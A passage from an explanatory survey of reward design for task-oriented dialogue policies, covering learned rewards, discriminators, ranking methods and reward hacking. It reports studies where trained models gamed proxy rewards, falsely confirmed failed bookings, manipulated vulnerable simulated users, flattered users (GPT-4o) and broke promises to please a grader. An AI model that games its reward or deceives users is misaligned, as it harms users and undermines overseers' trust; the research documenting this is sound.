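On calls kept out of training, the estimator identified the right level 54% of the time, averaged over the five levels, compared with 69% for people. It was within one level 94% of the time. An error of one level changes the reward by 5 points, as much as five extra turns, though Ultes considers it unimportant for the reward. The estimator scored 75% on a test that was easier because parts of the same call appeared in both the training and test data.

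None of the estimator's inputs refers to buses, so Ultes could use it unchanged for restaurants and hotels in Cambridge and San Francisco and for laptops. In simulations, policies trained with it succeeded about as often as policies trained on task success, achieved higher estimated quality and coped better with recognition errors. This is a strong result for a reward with no information about the user's goal. The reward probably works because smooth conversations in these domains usually succeed.

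Estimates of success can be wrong. Suppose the tourist says "centre", but the recogniser outputs "south" with high confidence and the tourist doesn't notice. The system never repeats a question, so the call looks excellent and earns nearly the full reward for the wrong restaurant. An estimator that also uses the words might detect the problem if the tourist objects. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, estimated satisfaction from the language of the conversation and reported a large improvement in task success when this estimate determined the reward.

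The quality reward is based on the experts' ratings in its corpus, so it applies their standards for a bus enquiry to someone choosing a laptop, who may be happy to answer more questions.

### Rewarding resemblance to good dialogues

Some methods need no ratings, only examples of dialogues that went well. Liu and Lane (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, trained two networks in competition. One is the dialogue policy. The other, the discriminator, reads a dialogue d and outputs D(d), the probability that it is one of the good examples and not the policy's work. Training the discriminator maximises

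$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim \text{examples}}[\log D(d)] + \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \text{policy}}[\log(1-D(d))]$$

The policy receives D(d) at the end of the dialogue as its only reward, so it learns to produce dialogues that the discriminator misclassifies as good examples. Training alternates between the two networks.

The examples were successful dialogues about finding a restaurant, some from the DSTC2 corpus and some from simulation. A program had selected them by checking the results against known goals. Liu and Lane report higher success rates than their baselines, but they also found a problem called covariate shift. As the policy changes, its dialogues become less like those the discriminator learned from, so the reward becomes less reliable. They dealt with this by getting feedback from some users.

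Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, combined this competition with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from people's behaviour. They assume that the probability of a human dialogue τ grows exponentially with its total reward:

$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}$$

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Their estimator f learns to score the turns of human dialogues in MultiWOZ higher than the policy's. The policy's reward for action a in state s is then

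$$\hat r(s,a) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The second term is larger for actions the policy rarely chooses, which discourages the policy from settling on one response too early. Because every turn has its own reward, this method also eases the credit-assignment problem. The table gives results with a rule-based simulated user.

| Reward | Success | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, based on the known goal | 59.1% | 9.8 |
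| Liu and Lane's discriminator | 61.2% | 12.5 |
| Takanobu and colleagues' rewards, added up and paid at the end | 76.4% | 7.5 |
| Takanobu and colleagues' rewards, paid each turn | 86.5% | 7.6 |

The estimator received no success labels, yet successful dialogues had an average return of 11.2 and failed ones −71.6. When Takanobu and colleagues used a neural simulated user that often gave unreasonable replies, the success rate fell to 19.7% with the learned reward and 18.3% with the hand-written one. The learned reward removes the need for a goal check, but training the policy still requires a user that replies sensibly.

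### When resemblance penalises a better strategy

A discriminator rewards what is common in the examples, which may not be what works best. In the earlier Cambridge example, asking about food first led to success 90% of the time and offering a restaurant at once 60% of the time. Suppose that the clerks in the corpus offered at once in 90% of conversations and asked first in only 10%. For a fixed policy, the ideal discriminator gives action a the value

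$$D(a) = \frac{p_{\text{corpus}}(a)}{p_{\text{corpus}}(a) + p_{\text{policy}}(a)}$$

If the policy always asks first, D is 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.09, for asking and 1 for offering. The reward therefore pushes the policy towards the worse strategy. The two networks balance when the policy asks first in 10% of conversations, as the clerks did, because the discriminator can then do no better than guess. The policy's success rate at that point is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60% = 63%, compared with 90% if it always asked first.

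Using only successful conversations as examples helps very little. Of every 100 conversations, 54 succeed after an immediate offer and 9 after a question about food, so asking first still makes up only 14% of the examples. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem in this case. Under the exponential formula, an action that is nine times as common must have a reward ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher.

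Real estimators don't reproduce the corpus this exactly, because they generalise between situations. The policy that Takanobu and colleagues trained had a success rate of 86.5%, against 75.0% for the people in the corpus. The human figure is probably low because the people playing the tourist sometimes forgot to ask for required information. The human clerks were better at finding venues that met the constraints, with a match rate of 95.3% against the policy's 83.9%.

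In *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2020) first trained a discriminator to distinguish human choices in MultiWOZ from those of a temporary generator, then froze it and trained the policy. This avoids the instability of training both at once and allows Q-learning, which can reuse old experience. Adding the discriminator's score to a hand-written reward raised success from 87.0% to 98.5% and shortened dialogues from 15.0 to 11.0 turns. But the hand-written reward still checked the user's goal, so the experiment doesn't show that the learned reward can replace that check.

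Li and colleagues created some of the discriminator's negative examples by taking recorded situations and replacing the clerk's action with a different one. If the clerk had offered a restaurant and the replacement was a question about food, the discriminator learned to treat a sensible question as a mistake.

Another of their experiments suggests that staying close to the corpus can lower a policy's success rate. A Q-learner with the hand-written reward trained on human dialogues as well as its own. It reached 90.6% success when the researchers gradually removed the human dialogues, but only 74.1% when they kept them throughout. Li and colleagues think the human examples limited exploration.

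The discriminator's reward can also carry over to new tasks. When Li and colleagues trained the discriminator without any hotel conversations, it still helped a policy learn to book hotels, though less than a discriminator trained on all the domains. But it learns to reward the clerks' habits in the corpus, whether or not those habits were why their conversations succeeded.

### Learning from rankings

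A ranking can favour a rare strategy if the dialogues that contain it score higher. Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2022) introduced CASPI, a method that uses this kind of ranking, in *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented Dialogue*. They trained ten models on different parts of MultiWOZ. After each round of training, each model generated replies for conversations outside its training set. The replies were poor at first and improved with training, which provided dialogues of varying quality to compare.

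A program scored each dialogue by adding the two corpus measures of task success, inform and success rate, to a weighted BLEU score for overlap with the human replies. CASPI then learns a reward for each turn so that the totals for two dialogues, R(τ₁) and R(τ₂), are in the same proportion as their scores, M(τ₁) and M(τ₂):

$$\frac{R(\tau_1)}{R(\tau_1)+R(\tau_2)} \approx \frac{M(\tau_1)}{M(\tau_1)+M(\tau_2)}$$

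If one dialogue scores three times as much as the other, both fractions should be 0.75. The turn rewards then determine how strongly the policy imitates each recorded reply. In one example, the turn that made the booking had the highest reward, and a polite closing remark had about a tenth of that. Ordinary imitation would have weighted the two turns equally.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended this from pairs to larger groups in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*. Their RewardNet matches the relative scores of three dialogues, while RewardMLE uses only the order of five, so it is less sensitive to small scoring errors. They argue that inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward to justify the recorded behaviour, whereas a reward learned from a ranking accounts for why some dialogues are better than others and may therefore lead to a policy that outperforms the recordings. In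 the Cambridge example, if dialogues that ask about food first score higher, asking can earn a higher reward even though the clerks seldom asked.

The usual summary score on MultiWOZ adds BLEU to the average of the inform and success rates. Feng and colleagues' two new versions, RewardNet and RewardMLE, scored 106.3 and 106.4, less than two points above CASPI's 104.8 in their rerun. They set the discount factor to zero to keep training stable, so a useful question gets credit for a later success only if the learned reward for its own turn already reflects that success.

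Ranking by an automatic score passes that score's faults on to the policy. BLEU is higher for replies worded like the clerk's, so some of the penalty for acting differently remains. Checking inform and success also requires the written goals in the corpus, although the finished policy doesn't need them. CASPI trained on 5% of the corpus scored well on the automatic measures, but people found its replies less appropriate than those of an older system trained on the whole corpus. Ramachandran and colleagues then had a person compare pairs of replies in 40 dialogues, and mixed these judgments with the automatic scores. Three people who rated 24 dialogues found the retrained system's replies about as appropriate as the older system's.

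### Simulated users that issue the reward

For language-model assistants, the reward often comes from a separate judge, as in *SpeakRL*. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ratings from the simulated user. After each reply, and before writing its next message, the simulator produces a private assessment that includes a rating from 1 to 5. The average of these ratings over the conversation is the assistant's reward. The ratings can therefore reflect dissatisfaction that a real user might not express, as when someone just rephrases a request after a poor answer.

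The training data came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The users hadn't rated the replies, so Naous and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro infer what each user thought of them, which produced 238,636 assessments. They then trained Google's Gemma models to generate both the assessments and the users' messages.

The simulated ratings were compared with human ratings on 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing, which the participants had rated themselves. The correlation was 0.38 to 0.40 for the trained simulators, depending on their size, and 0.24 to 0.34 for the same models with only a prompt. Training clearly improved the correlation for the two smaller sizes, but even the best correlation leaves most of the variation in human ratings unexplained.

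They also trained a small assistant by reinforcement learning with the 4-billion-parameter simulators, and tested it on realistic requests using checklists of requirements. The compute column gives the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met | Training compute (× 10¹⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 28.8% | n/a |
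| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Prompted | Simulated user | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Trained to rate replies | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Trained to rate replies | Simulated user | 41.4% | 2.45 |

The simulator's own ratings worked about as well as those of a much larger judge and required less than half the computation. The differences in quality are too small to show which source is better, since repeated tests of the same assistant varied by up to about one point. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also used to judge whether the answers met the requirements, so the test may share biases with the assessments used to train the simulator.

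This reward depends on stored data in two ways. The requests and the users' behaviour come from WildChat, and the opinions come from Gemini's reading of it. Naous and colleagues also told Gemini to consider only problems that a user could notice. This makes the ratings more realistic, but an assistant can earn full marks for a wrong answer if the user could not recognise the mistake.

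## How do policies exploit a proxy reward?

A proxy reward stands in for something the designer can't measure directly, such as whether the user got good help. An assistant can happen to earn full reward for a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning then makes that kind of answer more likely, and over many updates the assistant can come to give it regularly. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy reward rises while what it stands for stalls or falls.

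Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, define a faulty proxy by its effect on the best policy. Let J_r(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward r, and let π*_r be the best policy for r. A proxy r̂ is misspecified if

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r}) < J_r(\pi^*_r)$$

A proxy reward fails when the policy that scores highest on it falls short of what is achievable on the true reward. A proxy can give many wrong scores without failing in this way, as long as its top-scoring policy is also the best one for the user.

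The definition concerns fully trained policies, but a policy can also exploit a sound reward during training. The restaurant-booking learner described earlier gained about eight points of reward mostly by failing in fewer turns, although it would have earned far more by succeeding.

To notice reward hacking, a developer needs a second measure of quality that isn't used in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using a cheap language model as the judge that set the reward. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge also graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. At first both judges' scores rose. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount can't explain this, because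 its scores would still rise and fall with the other judge's. Yang and colleagues concede that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed.

### Why the highest scores come from the errors

Suppose the Cambridge tourist asks for a table at 18:30 and the booking tool returns an error because the restaurant is full. The policy can reply in three ways. The proxy score is the rating out of 10 that the tourist would give on the spot, and the true value is how much the reply helps. The figures are invented.

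| Reply | True value | Proxy score | Error in the proxy | Share before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, the booking failed." | 4 | 4 | 0 | 60% |
| "They're full at 18:30 but have a table at 19:15." | 8 | 6 | −2 | 39% |
| "Your table is booked. Enjoy your evening!" | 0 | 9 | +9 | 1% |

In a simple model of training, each round doubles a reply's weight once for every point of its proxy score, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

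| Rounds of training | Share of false confirmations | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 13% | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 60% | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 93% | 8.8 | 0.6 |

In the first round, the policy mostly shifts from the bare apology to the helpful alternative. The proxy ranks those two correctly, so both averages rise. But no honest reply scores higher than the helpful one, which scores 6, so any average above 6 must come from the false confirmation, whose score is entirely error. A developer who watched only the proxy would see improvement in every round.

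The proxy also looks accurate before training, because it correctly ranks 99% of the policy's replies. Its one serious error is on a reply the policy hardly ever gives. Training makes rare high-scoring replies common, so testing a reward on ordinary dialogues can miss the errors that matter most.

Training can favour a hacked answer over a correct one even when both get the same reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which this happens for rewards that only pass or fail an answer. It could happen, for example, if the hack is easier to produce, because the policy would then try it more often and training would reinforce it more often.

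In the example, stopping after one round would give the best result, but only someone who could measure the true value would know when to stop. Lowering the false confirmation's score below 6 would also work, because the helpful reply would then score highest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built a repair method on this idea. People compare the behaviour of the policy trained on the proxy with that of a reference policy, and the method uses their comparisons to learn a correction that mainly lowers the reward for behaviour they dislike. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, none of which involved dialogue, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

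How to repair a reward depends on where the error comes from. A designer may have written a rule that leaves something out, a learned reward may have picked up a misleading pattern, or the policy may be able to influence the person who gives the rating.

### Rules that leave something out

The agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks by sending empty messages, which exploited a gap in a rule. Nobody had trained it to do so, so the result shows only that the gap exists. The negotiating agents in *Deal or No Deal?* did learn to exploit a gap, since their messages drifted away from English when the reward covered only the deal.

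Such gaps matter more now that developers use benchmark tests as training rewards. *SpeechGym* (2026) trains voice agents with the unmodified test from τ²-bench. Each task uses some of five yes-or-no checks. These include the database and text checks described earlier, and a check that the customer's phone has the right settings. The reward is the product of the checks:

$$R = \prod_{c} r_c, \qquad r_c \in \{0,1\}$$

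The reward is zero if any check fails. But an agent could change the right order without confirming the caller's identity and still earn the full reward, unless one of the task's checks covered that step.

*SENTINEL* (2026), which trains agents on retail tasks like those in τ²-bench, closes this gap with an extra rule. The agent loses 0.5 points if it changes data before completing the identity checks that the shop's policy requires. If success is worth 1 point, skipping the checks increases the expected reward only when it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. The developers had to foresee this fault to write the penalty, as they must for every rule they add.

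### Errors in a learned reward

How a policy exploits a reward depends on how its answers are scored. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts the gaming of explicit rules, typical when a program checks the answer, with the flattery, self-praise and padding that appear when a language model scores it.

Meta observed this kind of exploitation in a live chatbot whose users can put a heart on a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. The predictor looked reliable because its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They then trained new versions with the prediction as part of the reward, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for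 safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so in the predictor's training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one conversation where the user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version said goodbye turn after turn.

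Users did give more hearts, so the predictor succeeded at predicting them. The mistake was to treat every heart as a sign of a good reply, when many mark the end of a chat. The ten earlier versions couldn't expose this because nobody had trained them to collect hearts. The reward also relied on a rare reaction. The 28% increase took hearts from about 0.10% of replies to 0.13%.

### What a counselling policy learned to exploit

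The most detailed account of how this develops in dialogue comes from October 2026. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one language model to reply as a mental-health counsellor and another to write short stories. In both cases the reward came from a preference reward model, which learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. It gives each response y to a conversation x a score, and the difference between two scores predicts which response a person would prefer:

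$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. For counselling, the preferences came from clinical psychologists, so the reward was based on more expert judgement than most.

Training ran for 200 steps, with 16 responses to each of 32 prompts at every step. Baldo and colleagues tested the counsellor on MindEval. In this test, a language model plays 50 different patients for ten turns each, and another model rates the conversations from 1 to 6. The reward model's score rose throughout training, while the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39.

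By the end of training, about 60% of the counsellor's replies to new conversations began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. Many replies asked several questions at once or offered the patient a list of options. Others praised the patient for insights the patient hadn't expressed, or explained the science behind a simple breathing exercise. A judge that checked for 20 such habits found at least one in over 90% of replies, and more than four per reply on average.

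In one conversation, the patient had just admitted that irritation with a family member "kinda took over". The trained policy said "Okay", recounted the patient's week, listed three exercises to try at brunch that morning and asked which felt workable. A policy trained with the remedy described below only asked what had happened when the irritation built up.

The policy said "Okay" and offered two options regardless of the conversation. One "Okay" does no harm, and a counsellor may sometimes have good reason to offer two options, so each reply may look fine by itself. A reward that scores one reply at a time therefore can't capture this pattern. The story-writing policy became even more uniform, using the word "galactic" in almost all its stories, whatever the prompt. Habits also spread to the private reasoning that the model writes before its answer, which the reward model never scored.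 The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum where the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy keeps the reward model and subtracts penalties for bad habits as they appear. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, along with their scores and whether each one beat the average for its prompt. It looks for faults in the high-scoring responses, since training already discourages the low-scoring ones. It can add one new penalty at a time, and only with evidence from at least two different prompts. A smaller model then checks every new response against the current list. The reward becomes

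$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times \text{number of penalties triggered}$$

A reply that scores 1.4 but triggers three penalties ends up at −0.1, below a plain reply that scores 0.9 and triggers none. The system drops a penalty from the list once no response in a sample triggers it. The process produced 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. Rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at a low level.

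The next table compares the two kinds of training. MindEval scores range from 1 to 6 and story benchmark scores from 0 to 100. "At the end" means the average over the last 50 steps.

| Task | Reward | Reward model's score at the end | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
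| Stories | Reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories | With penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With penalties, both policies reached a higher peak and then slipped only a little, so the penalties slowed the decline but did not fully prevent it. In counselling, the penalties lowered the reward model's score by only 0.08 points. By the formula above, a psychologist would prefer the unpenalised reply about 52% of the time. The biggest difference on MindEval was in how natural and unformulaic the replies were, which scored 3.66 with penalties and 2.52 without.

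The same language model wrote the penalties and judged MindEval, so the higher score might only reflect that model's biases. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations, and both also scored the penalised policy higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points. These ratings still come from language models judging conversations with simulated patients. The method also can't penalise a habit until it has appeared in several responses.

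### Does a whole conversation expose the trick?

In the experiments so far, the counselling policy wrote a single reply to a recorded conversation, so the reward model was never given a conversation in which the policy opened four replies in a row with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a simulated patient. The policy wrote up to four replies, with the patient answering in between. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation before it, and the reward was the average of these scores. In principle, the reward model could now give repetitive replies lower scores.

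With the reward model alone, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. With penalties, the MindEval score again stayed high. The 13 penalties from this run targeted some familiar habits, such as stacked questions and questions with built-in options. The reward model had learned from people's preferences between single replies, which may be why giving it the earlier replies didn't help enough.

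They also tried to fix the reward model itself. From the training responses they built about 15,000 new pairs, each with a good reply that triggered no penalties and a reply to the same conversation that triggered at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so examples and trained a new reward model, but a policy trained on it hacked it too. Most of the penalties in this run were new, and some were for the opposite fault, such as a one-word sign-off with no warmth. Stacked questions also came back. The old and new reward models scored 78.5% and 78.6% on ordinary test pairs, so accuracy on those pairs did not indicate how either would hold up in training.

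### When the policy can influence the rater

In the restaurant example, the policy raises its reward by changing what the rater believes. The tourist gives a false confirmation 9 out of 10 because they believe it. A reward model that predicted the tourist's ratings perfectly would also give it a 9, so a more accurate reward model wouldn't help.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this behaviour with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on conversations labelled with a simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, the assistant tried to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had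 gone through, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, users asked for support with a harmful habit. Most gave sound advice better ratings, but a minority favoured encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their habit, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions often implied that these users were gullible or dependent, but the effect persisted when Williams and colleagues removed that hint. Such behaviour would barely change an average over all users. The model also scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

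Two obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved scores on the standard tests, which could make a developer overconfident. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch. For example, it raised doubts about the weather at their destination.

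Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they tested no real people. The experiment therefore shows what training does when some users reward bad behaviour, but it does not measure how many users do. The conversations were only one or two turns long. In trials of up to ten turns, training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

### The GPT-4o update

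A few months later, a milder form of the problem appeared in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the product's main model. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

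OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI noted can favour agreeable answers. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

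The checks before release failed to catch the model's sycophancy. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results. Those results partly measured whether users liked the answers, as the new reward did, so they weren't an independent check on it.

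### Would a better reward model solve the problem?

The evidence suggests that policies exploited these rewards partly because the rewards were not good enough. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that three leading models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

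But a strong judge can only apply the criteria it has. The three leading models compared medical answers from the original model and the policy trained with the strong judge. They chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the criteria, but the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. It is easier to list the facts that belong in a good answer than all the ways an answer can go wrong. About 90% of the weight in the criteria went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or faults it should avoid.

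Making the target less predictable also helps only in part. Yang and colleagues ignored a random selection of the criteria at each training step so that the policy couldn't rely on any one of them. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with all the criteria in use, and 16.4 points when about half were dropped. Another common idea is to combine several reward models in the hope that they don't share errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* cites 2024 work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which errors remained even when models were combined.

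### Would rewarding only the final outcome solve it?

A reward based on results instead of words removes many of these opportunities. If the reward depends on the final state of a database, a policy can't raise it by beginning every reply with "Okay" or adding a cheerful goodbye. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that rewards a program can verify allow much longer training than preference models do. But counselling and story-writing have no final state for a program to check.

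Even where a database test exists, it may not separate a good reply from a bad one. If the tourist in the example would accept a table at 19:15, the correct database contains a booking, so the false confirmation fails the test. If the tourist would accept only 18:30, the correct database contains no booking, and all three replies pass, including the false confirmation. Zhu and colleagues' silent agent passed so many airline tasks for the same reason.

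Training on outcomes may also teach a model to pay attention to the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. In one coding task, a late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. All the main tests involved coding, so they don't show how strong the tendency would be in a customer-service conversation.

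## What can a policy learn from a fixed corpus?

A policy trained on a fixed corpus can't try a reply and see what happens, as it could with people or simulated users. The corpus shows only what followed the actions that someone took. If the clerk offered the Cambridge tourist a restaurant straight away, nobody knows how that tourist would have answered a question about food. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call questions about what would have happened counterfactual queries. Offline learning can't avoid them, because a policy can only improve on the recorded behaviour by doing something different.

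### Twelve dialogues out of 311

Even an unusually suitable corpus can contain little evidence about a particular policy. NJFun, the telephone guide to New Jersey, chose at random during training, so every sensible combination of choices had some chance of occurring. But when Singh and colleagues looked for training dialogues in which all the random choices agreed with the policy they had learned, they found only 12 out of 311.

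Although the policy covers 42 states, a single call passes through only a few of them. If a call contains k random two-way choices, the chance that all of them match a given policy is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k} = \frac{1}{2^k}$$

The share is 1 in 16 for four choices, 1 in 32 for five, 1 in 1,024 for ten and about 1 in a million for twenty. In NJFun it was 1 in 26.

Ten of the 12 matching calls (83%) completed the task. With so few calls, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. The five standard hand-written policies that Singh and colleagues used for comparison had between 5 and 15 matching calls each.

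Singh and colleagues learned more from the data by breaking the calls into single steps. For each state and action, they counted how often each next state followed, which gave them a model of how callers respond. A call that differs from the learned policy in its first choice can still provide evidence about the third. In the opening state, 155 calls used one greeting and 156 used the other. But the method works only if the state contains everything relevant about the conversation so far. Singh and colleagues limited the number of states to 62 so that most would have enough data, and therefore left out details such as the average recognition confidence over the whole call.

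This model predicted that the learned policy would complete 77% of tasks. With new callers, it completed 64%. Random choices achieved 52%, so the improvement was only about half what the model had predicted. Chance may account for some of the shortfall, since only 21 people took part in the test. The search for the best policy is another likely cause. Across 1,000 randomly chosen policies, the model's predictions roughly agreed with the results of matching calls. But the learner picked the policy with the highest prediction out of 2^42, and errors in the data are likely to have inflated that prediction.

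### Why reweighting the corpus doesn't solve the problem

Statisticians have a standard way to estimate how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. It is called importance sampling, and it multiplies each dialogue's return by a weight:

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here π is the new policy and π_β is the one that produced the data. In NJFun, each matching choice multiplies the weight by 1/0.5 = 2, and one mismatch makes it zero. A matching call with four choices has a weight of 16, and one with eight has a weight of 256. Singh and colleagues instead took a plain average of the matching calls. This favours short calls, because a call with three choices is more likely to match by chance than one with six. The weights correct this, but a few long calls can dominate the result.

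The problem is far worse for a model that chooses every word. Suppose the system produces 300 words in a dialogue, and the new policy gives each word a probability 10% higher than the old policy did. The weight is then 1.1^300, or about 2.6 trillion. Levine and colleagues conclude that even improved versions of this estimator vary too much to be useful in many practical problems.

### Human conversations cover less

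People don't choose at random, so a corpus may contain few or no conversations that follow a better policy. Suppose a better policy would take an option that clerks choose only 10% of the time at each of three points in the conversation. If the clerks' choices are independent, one conversation in 1,000 matches the policy at all three points, which is about ten in a corpus the size of MultiWOZ. If the clerks never take the option at one of those points, no conversation matches, however large the corpus.

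The clerks' reasons for their choices also matter. A clerk might ask about food first only when the tourist sounds undecided. Undecided tourists may book less often whatever the clerk does, so the corpus would make the question look harmful. Choosing questions at random prevents this, because the system is then as likely to ask a decided tourist as an undecided one. With human data, a learner can correct for this bias only if its record of the conversation includes whatever the clerk was reacting to.

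### How untried actions come to look good

Offline reinforcement learning often uses the same Q-learning update as live training, but applies it to recorded turns:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \;\leftarrow\; r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

The Bellman update takes the reward and the next state from the recording, but it takes the maximum over every action available next, including those that nobody in the corpus took. This means the learner can find something better than the recorded behaviour, but it also makes the method unreliable, because a neural network will produce a value for any action, and its values for untried actions are guesses.

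Suppose that after the tourist's opening sentence the network correctly values asking about food at 14 and offering a restaurant at 10. Five other acts, such as reading out every restaurant in the centre, would each return 8, but no clerk ever tried them, and the network's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 points too high or too low. The chance that at least one estimate is too high is 31 in 32. The learner then values that act at 16, chooses it over asking about food, and gets a return of 8 instead of 14. The next update uses the false 16 to estimate the value of the previous turn, so earlier estimates become too high as well.

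Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) point out in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* that this optimism is useful when a learner can explore. The learner tries the overvalued act, receives about 8 and lowers its estimate. An offline learner can't try the act, so its estimate stays too high. The chatbots in their experiments chose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000, so nearly all possible actions were untried.

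### Two remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Jaques and colleagues start with a language model that gives each word a a probability p(a | s), and penalise the policy for moving away from it. The policy maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_t \left[\frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{c} + \log p(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The second term rewards likely words, the third rewards variety, and the constant c determines how much the reward counts. For a single decision, the best policy under this formula chooses each action in proportion to

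$$p(a)\,e^{r(a)/c}$$

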